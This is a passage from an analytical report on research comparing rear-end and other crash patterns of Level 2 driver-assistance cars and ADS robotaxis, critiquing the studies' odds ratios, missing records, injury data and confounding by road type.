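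To calculate a proper crash rate, researchers need the number of miles driven with the system engaged, broken down by road type. PARTS calls this refinement "essential" for evaluating features that drivers often switch off. Researchers would then have to compare that rate with the rate for manual driving in the same models on the same roads, with AEB on in both cases. They would also need the driver's age, the time of day and some measure of traffic, since people may engage Level 2 when driving is easy and take over when it becomes difficult. The crash records would need the changes that IIHS has asked NHTSA to make, and would have to include the crashes that manufacturers now never hear about.

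Detecting whether Level 2 reduces these crashes would require a large but attainable amount of driving. If cars with AEB strike another vehicle 0.091 times per million miles in manual driving, as in the MITRE data, and engaging Level 2 cuts that rate by a fifth, a study would need about 3.9 billion miles of each kind of driving to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Those miles would include about 350 striking crashes in manual driving and 280 with Level 2 engaged. If freeway rates are 62 percent lower, the study would need about 10 billion miles of each.

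Autopilot alone had passed 3 billion miles by 2020, so a study that pooled several manufacturers' data could probably reach these totals. Five of the nine carmakers in the MITRE study already supplied mileage transmitted automatically by their cars, but they did not supply a record of when Level 2 was engaged.

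## Studies that compare the two categories directly

There is no crash rate for engaged Level 2 systems, so researchers who compare the two categories directly have to compare shares of reported crashes. An early study found that Level 2 cars were hit from behind in a larger share of their crashes than ADS vehicles were, but a much larger study from 2025 found the opposite. The 2025 study is probably right about which category has the larger share, because its result fits the federal damage records and the early study had to leave out most of its Level 2 crashes. But much of any difference could come from the roads on which people use the systems.

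### The early finding about Level 2 cars

*Characteristics of Rear-End Collisions*, by Huang, Wen and He, used the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA by 15 May 2022, which covered 130 ADS crashes and 392 Level 2 crashes. To classify a crash, the researchers needed to know which parts of both vehicles had made contact and how the other vehicle had been moving. Every ADS record contained this information, but only 84 of the Level 2 records did, so the researchers dropped the other 308.

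They counted a crash as a rear-end collision only if the automated vehicle was the one struck.

| | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Struck from behind | 44 | 52 |
| All other crashes | 40 | 78 |
| Struck share | 52.4% | 40.0% |

A Level 2 car that ran into a stopped car would be among the 40 other crashes, along with sideswipes and collisions with barriers, so the study can't show which category more often hits the vehicle ahead. A later paper, *Machine Learning Assessment of Crash Severity in ADS and ADAS-L2 Involved Crashes* (2025), omits this limitation when it summarises the finding as a "higher rate of rear-end collisions" for Level 2. A reader would take that to mean more rear-end crashes per mile, whether the Level 2 car struck the other vehicle or was struck.

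Even for struck vehicles, the difference is uncertain. Huang and colleagues don't report a simple odds ratio, but one can be calculated from their counts. The odds that a vehicle in a crash was struck from behind were 52 to 78 (0.67) for ADS vehicles and 44 to 40 (1.1) for Level 2 cars. This gives an odds ratio of 0.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.35 to 1.05. The interval includes 1, so chance alone could plausibly explain the difference.

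### Why the published odds ratio is so much lower

The odds ratio that Huang and colleagues did publish is 0.03, which would mean that the odds were 97 percent lower for ADS vehicles. It comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome. One of the factors is the speed gap ratio:

speed gap ratio = (speed limit − vehicle's speed) ÷ speed limit

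The ratio is 0 for a vehicle travelling at the speed limit, 0.5 for one at half the limit and 1 for one that has stopped. For crashes in which the other vehicle was going straight, the published coefficients give:

ln(odds of being struck from behind) = −0.70 + 1.68*s* − 3.37*a* + 4.19*as*

Here *s* is the speed gap ratio, and *a* is 1 for an ADS vehicle and 0 for a Level 2 car. The last term lets the difference between the categories change with speed. The odds ratio is therefore exp(−3.37 + 4.19*s*), and it equals 0.03 only when *s* is 0. Putting other speeds into the same equation gives very different answers:

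| Automated vehicle's speed | Speed gap ratio | Predicted struck share, Level 2 | Predicted struck share, ADS | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the speed limit | 0 | 33% | 2% | 0.03 |
| Half the speed limit | 0.5 | 53% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Stopped | 1 | 73% | 86% | 2.3 |

For a stopped vehicle, the result reverses, and the ADS vehicle has the higher odds. The odds are equal at a speed gap ratio of about 0.8, which corresponds to a vehicle travelling at 6 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Most ADS vehicles had already stopped when another driver hit them from behind, so the bottom row describes the usual case better than the top row.

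The reversal is not firm evidence either. The published standard errors aren't enough to calculate a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 2.3, because the two coefficients behind it were estimated together and their errors are probably correlated. The reversal also holds only if the other vehicle was going straight. The odds ratio for a stopped vehicle is 0.32 if the other vehicle was turning or changing lanes, and 0.01 for all its other movements.

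That last figure shows a problem with the model. The "other" movements include reversing, and a driver who reverses into a robotaxi hits it with the back of the car, so the crash can't be a rear-end collision under the study's definition, whatever the ADS did. The other vehicle's movement therefore partly describes the crash type rather than causing it, and an odds ratio that holds it constant is hard to interpret.

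### What the 308 missing crashes could change

The true struck share for Level 2 cars could range from 11 percent (44 of 392), if none of the 308 dropped cars had been struck from behind, to 90 percent (352 of 392), if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely. The Level 2 share would match the ADS share of 40 percent if about 113 of the dropped cars, or 37 percent, had been struck from behind. If fewer had been, the Level 2 share would be lower than the ADS share, which would reverse the study's main finding.

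Some evidence suggests that the number was lower. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), which covers the same 392 crashes, found that the front was the most commonly damaged part of the Level 2 car. If most of the cars had been struck from behind, rear damage should normally have been the most common. This isn't conclusive, because many crash reports had no damage information and a single report can list several damaged areas.

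The way the researchers selected crashes may also have raised the share in which the Level 2 car was struck from behind. They needed to know how the other vehicle was moving, but a crash into a barrier involves no other vehicle. If companies left the fields about the other vehicle blank for such crashes, the researchers dropped many crashes in which nobody could have hit the Level 2 car from behind. Telematics, the data that a car sends to its manufacturer, was also one of the two most common sources of Level 2 reports. A car can transmit the fact that its airbag deployed, but it may not record where the other vehicle was damaged. Crashes known only from telematics were therefore probably more likely to be dropped, and in those crashes the airbag would often have deployed because the Level 2 car had hit something.

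### Whether late takeovers explain why Level 2 cars were hit

In a separate model of the 84 Level 2 crashes, the odds that the Level 2 car was struck from behind were 7.7 times as high on highways, freeways and rural roads as on city streets (95 percent confidence interval, 2.0 to 30), and 15.6 times as high as at intersections (2.8 to 87).

Huang and colleagues suggest that drivers rely too heavily on Level 2 systems on these roads and don't take over until the situation is critical, so the car brakes hard and the driver behind can't stop in time.

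A driver who takes over late from a Level 2 system could brake hard and be hit from behind, but only within a short interval. A car travelling at 70 mph needs about 163 metres to stop at a comfortable 3 m/s² and about 70 metres at a hard 7 m/s², and it covers the difference in roughly three seconds. If the driver reacts to a stopped queue during those three seconds, hard braking will still avoid the queue but may surprise the driver behind. If the driver reacts any later, the Level 2 car hits the queue. NHTSA's Autopilot review found many drivers who reacted this late, braking less than a second before impact or not at all. Late takeover is therefore a much better explanation for Level 2 cars hitting things than for other vehicles hitting them.

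An ordinary traffic jam would explain the pattern more simply. In the Level 2 model, each increase of 0.1 in the speed gap ratio raised the odds of being struck by 27 percent (5 to 57 percent), so the struck cars tended to be moving slowly for the road they were on. This result would fit a Level 2 car that slows smoothly for a freeway queue, without a takeover, and is hit by an inattentive driver. The crash reports don't include braking records, so they can't show which explanation is right.

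The equivalent model for ADS vehicles is less reliable. On city streets, each increase of 0.1 in the speed gap ratio multiplied the odds of being struck by about 10, with an interval of 1.35 to 235. A stopped vehicle would then have nearly 100,000 times the odds of one travelling at half the speed limit, which is implausibly large. Estimates like this usually mean that a model has too few crashes for its number of factors. The direction of the effect is still believable, because slow vehicles are easier to hit from behind.

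### The order of events in 202 crashes

Another study involving two of the same researchers points the other way. In *A Comparison of Patterns and Contributing Factors of ADAS and ADS Involved Crashes*, Yan, Huang and He used companies' written accounts to reconstruct the sequence of events in each crash. After removing obvious duplicates, they had 697 Level 2 reports and 357 ADS reports. Companies had redacted the narrative in 80 percent of the Level 2 reports and 22 percent of the ADS reports. After the researchers excluded these and accounts with too little detail, 92 Level 2 crashes and 110 ADS crashes remained.

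They turned each account into a short sequence of events. The most common sequence, found in 42 crashes, was "automated vehicle stops, other vehicle proceeds, the two make contact". They then counted the changes needed to turn one sequence into another and grouped the most similar sequences into five patterns. One pattern, in which the automated vehicle had stopped before the other vehicle hit it, accounted for 57 of the 110 ADS crashes (52 percent) but only nine of the 92 Level 2 crashes (10 percent).

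Ten of the 57 ADS vehicles were hit by a reversing vehicle, and none of the nine Level 2 cars was. Excluding those ten, the ADS share is still 43 percent. The comparison omits automated vehicles that were still moving when another driver hit them, so it doesn't give the full struck share for either category. But if Level 2 cars were struck from behind in more than half of their crashes, more of them would probably have stopped before being hit.

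The event counts also show roughly the reverse pattern. The other vehicle had stopped before contact in nine Level 2 crashes and two ADS crashes, and in most of these the automated vehicle was moving and presumably struck it. Another 20 Level 2 cars and 10 ADS vehicles hit objects.

The sequences also bear on the late-takeover explanation. The accounts mentioned a distracted driver or a driving error in ten Level 2 crashes. In seven of these the Level 2 car hit an object, and in none was it hit after stopping. Ten cases are few, though, and an owner whose car was hit from behind would have little reason to mention being distracted.

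Yan and colleagues also built regression models, which need to be read more cautiously than the event counts. Only four Level 2 records and 44 ADS records were complete, so they filled the gaps with values predicted from the other records. At least one detail, such as speed, weather or road type, was therefore an estimate in 88 of the 92 Level 2 crashes. They checked that the filled-in data had a similar overall distribution to the original data, but this doesn't show that the individual values were right. Crashes with missing speeds may also differ from those with known speeds. The counts of stopped vehicles avoid this problem because they come directly from the narratives.

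One regression result is also nearly circular. In the models, faster automated vehicles were less likely to be in the group that had stopped, which would be true of any vehicle.

### Larger samples and the opposite result

The next comparison, *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2024), seemed to support the early finding. It used 1,001 Level 2 crashes from NHTSA and 548 ADS crashes from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. In its summary table, the rear of the automated vehicle was the point of contact in 52 percent of Level 2 crashes and 45 percent of ADS crashes.

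The Level 2 figures look unreliable, however. At the time, companies had to report a Level 2 crash only if it had a serious outcome or involved a vulnerable road user. In the table, airbags deployed in 8 percent of the Level 2 crashes, a vehicle needed towing in 8 percent, someone had at least a moderate injury in 6 percent, and the car hit a pedestrian or motorcycle in 3 percent. Even without overlap, these groups would make up only 25 percent of the crashes, so most had no apparent reason to be reported. The researchers may have treated missing information as "no".

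At least one number must also be wrong in each of the table's Level 2 rows for front and rear contact. A yes-or-no measure with a share of *p* must have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and most rows of the table give this value in the column labelled as a standard deviation. For Level 2 rear contact, a share of 0.52 should give 0.250, but the table has 0.222. For Level 2 front contact, a share of 0.28 should give 0.202, but the table has 0.220. The ADS rows for front and rear contact fit the formula closely.

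*Association Analysis of ADAS and ADS Accidents* (2025) compared 3,015 Level 2 and 1,085 ADS crash records from NHTSA. Frontal collisions made up 68 percent of the Level 2 crashes and 27 percent of the ADS crashes. Another vehicle hit the Level 2 car from behind in at most about 20 percent of crashes and hit the ADS vehicle from behind in 45 percent.

The study describes the 68 percent as crashes in which the Level 2 car hit another vehicle. That can't be right, because only 67 percent of its Level 2 crashes involved another vehicle, and in some of those the Level 2 car was struck. The figure probably includes cars that hit barriers and other objects. It is good evidence that most of the reported Level 2 crashes were front impacts, but it doesn't give the share of cars that ran into the vehicle ahead.

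| Study | What it counted | Level 2 | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Struck from behind | 52% of 84 | 40% of 130 |
| Yan and colleagues | Stopped, then hit | 10% of 92 | 52% of 110 |
| Ding and colleagues | Rear contact | 52% of 1,001 | 45% of 548 |
| *Association Analysis of ADAS and ADS Accidents* | Struck from behind | About 20% at most, of 3,015 | 45% of 1,085 |

The ADS figures are all between 40 and 52 percent, even though the studies used different sources and definitions. The Level 2 figures vary more, from 10 to 52 percent, and the records of those crashes are much less complete.

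In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) also associate Level 2 cars with front damage. They sorted 2,380 NHTSA records into four groups of similar crashes. Three groups involved mainly Level 2 cars, mostly Teslas that had been going straight on fast roads. The fourth involved mainly ADS vehicles, of which 40 percent had stopped before the crash and 47 percent were at intersections.

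Within each group, the researchers looked for features that tended to occur together. In one Level 2 group, when the car was a Tesla and the other vehicle had rear damage, the Tesla had front damage 95 percent of the time. The figure is high because a vehicle hit in the rear has usually been hit by the other vehicle's front, so it does not measure how often Teslas struck other vehicles. Only about 7 percent of the crashes in that group had all three features.

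The grouping method is also weak because it converts categories such as types of weather into numbers and measures the distance between them. The groups can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether rain is number 2 or number 5. The contrast between front and rear damage probably doesn't depend on this choice, since it is also clear in other data. But the researchers' conclusion that automated Jaguars are "prone to rear-end collisions" is too strong, because it doesn't account for how far the Jaguars drove.

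All these studies also rely on Level 2 crash reports, which are biased towards front impacts. The true struck share for Level 2 cars is probably higher than the 2025 figure of 20 percent or less, but nobody knows by how much.

### Who was driving when an ADS vehicle hit another

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) combined California and NHTSA records of 1,099 ADS crashes. In 252 of them, another vehicle hit an ADS vehicle from behind, and in 67, an ADS vehicle hit another vehicle from behind. The ADS vehicle was the striking vehicle in 21 percent of these rear-end crashes, far above the 3 percent that Wiacek found in the federal data.

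Much of the gap comes from who was driving. Wiacek included only crashes in which the ADS had been engaged at some point in the last 30 seconds, whereas California's reports also cover test vehicles that a person was driving. The percentages in the paper give these approximate counts:

| In control at impact | ADS vehicle struck | ADS vehicle striking | Striking crashes per struck crash |
|---|---|---|---|
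| ADS | 161 | 19 | 0.12 |
| Human | 91 | 48 | 0.53 |

The ADS ratio is almost the same as the 0.121 that Jang calculated for driverless vehicles. The match is encouraging but may be partly coincidental, since Jang counted only the more serious crashes and most of the ADS vehicles here had a safety driver.

Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that human drivers reacted more slowly than the ADS or failed to notice the vehicle ahead. Some of these drivers may instead have taken over from an ADS that was about to hit something, a possibility that also applies to the federal counts.

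The 2025 study has similar counts. Of its ADS vehicles, 295 were struck from behind and 106 struck the vehicle ahead, with a human in control in 66 percent of the striking crashes. Excluding crashes with a human in control leaves about 36 striking and 183 struck crashes, a striking-to-struck ratio of 0.20. This ratio is higher than in the other studies, possibly because of how the researchers classified crashes. If they relied on damage alone, a van reversing into the front of a robotaxi would look like the robotaxi rear-ending the van.

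Abdel-Aty and Ding also matched each of 548 ADS crashes in California with five crashes involving ordinary vehicles at the same place or nearby, on the same type of road and at a similar time. The odds ratio for rear-end crashes was 0.46 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.32 to 0.66), which they describe as a lower risk for ADS vehicles. But the model includes only crashes, so the result concerns the mix of crash types, not the risk of crashing.

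This is the only study here that matches crashes by location, but it excludes Level 2 cars because the researchers considered them too similar to human-driven ones. Although that choice is reasonable for their purpose, it means the matching cannot be used to compare Level 2 and ADS crashes.

### Why the injury comparisons conflict

In Abdel-Aty and Ding's data, 18 percent of crashes in which an ADS vehicle was struck from behind caused moderate or major injuries, compared with 33 percent of those in which it struck the vehicle ahead. Most of the more serious crashes in the second group happened while a human was driving the ADS vehicle and both vehicles were moving. The difference may therefore reflect speed and whether a human was driving more than which vehicle was in front.

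Comparisons between the two categories are much less reliable. Ding and colleagues recorded no injury in 89 percent of Level 2 crashes and 66 percent of ADS crashes, which would suggest that the Level 2 crashes were milder. This is hard to believe, since the Level 2 crashes happened at higher speeds and companies had to report them only if they were serious.

By contrast, *Machine Learning Assessment of Crash Severity in ADS and ADAS-L2 Involved Crashes*, which covers 2,193 Level 2 crashes and 1,434 ADS crashes, found a substantially higher proportion of injuries among Level 2 crashes than among ADS crashes. However, severity was unknown in 82 percent of the Level 2 records, and the researchers removed those records before building their models.

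The result can depend on how researchers treat crashes of unknown severity. Deaths occurred in 2.2 percent of all Level 2 crashes, but in about 12 percent of those with a known severity. Similarly, the 11 crashes with a serious injury or death in NHTSA's 2022 summary are 11 percent of the 98 crashes of known severity but 3 percent of all 392. Companies are probably more likely to learn about a death than about a bruise, so the higher percentages exaggerate the danger. Assuming that no one was hurt in the unknown cases would understate it.

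Ding and colleagues avoided some of this by building a separate injury model for each category. Contact with the rear of a Level 2 car lowered the probability of a moderate or worse injury by 0.3 percentage points. For ADS vehicles, rear contact lowered the probability of a minor injury by 3.3 points but raised the probability of a worse one by 0.4 points. Most of these effects are very small, and for Level 2 cars the paper's conclusion lists rear impact as a factor that increases serious injuries, which contradicts its table. These results are not a sound basis for saying that being hit from behind is more dangerous in one category than in the other.

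### How the roads alone could create the difference

In Ding and colleagues' data, 67 percent of Level 2 crashes happened on highways, while 94 percent of ADS crashes happened at intersections or on local streets. About 80 percent of the ADS vehicles were travelling at 20 mph or less, compared with 13 percent of the Level 2 vehicles.

This matters because the type of road affects how often a car is hit from behind, whatever system it uses. In the invented example below, two fleets differ only in where they drive. Each fleet's cars are struck from behind in 40 percent of their crashes on city streets and 60 percent of their crashes on highways.

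| | Level 2 fleet | ADS fleet |
|---|---|---|
| City crashes | 30 | 90 |
| Struck from behind in the city | 12 | 36 |
| Highway crashes | 70 | 10 |
| Struck from behind on highways | 42 | 6 |
| Struck share of all 100 crashes | 54% | 42% |

The odds ratio is 0.62, almost the same as the one from Huang and colleagues' raw counts, even though the fleets do not differ on either type of road. Swapping the two percentages, so that 60 percent of city crashes and 40 percent of highway crashes are struck-from-behind crashes, lowers the Level 2 share to 46 percent and raises the ADS share to 58 percent, which reverses the apparent difference between the fleets.

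Roads could explain the real figures, though the example doesn't prove that they do. The main model in Huang and colleagues' study leaves out road type. The speed gap ratio can't substitute for it, because a car stopped in a freeway queue and a robotaxi stopped at a red light both have a ratio of 1. The researchers acknowledged that they weren't comparing the categories under the same conditions, and said doing so would be "practically infeasible" on roads that one of the systems wasn't designed for.

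That objection was strong in 2022 but is weaker now that some robotaxis use freeways and many drivers use Level 2 systems on city streets. In *Driving with Influence*, Astle and Haus (2026) looked for patterns within different types of road, using 657 Level 2 and 715 ADS crash records available as of August 2025. The type of collision and the movements of both vehicles beforehand were among the factors that best distinguished the two categories. This is some evidence that the contrast doesn't come entirely from the mix of roads. The study is exploratory, though, and comparing crashes on the same type of road doesn't remove the differences in reporting.

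Other recent federal work doesn't fill the gap. Espeland's presentation has "L2-L5" in its title but analyses only ADS crashes.

Even a perfect comparison of crash shares on one type of road would not show the risk per mile. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that counts from the General Order can't support safety comparisons without exposure data.
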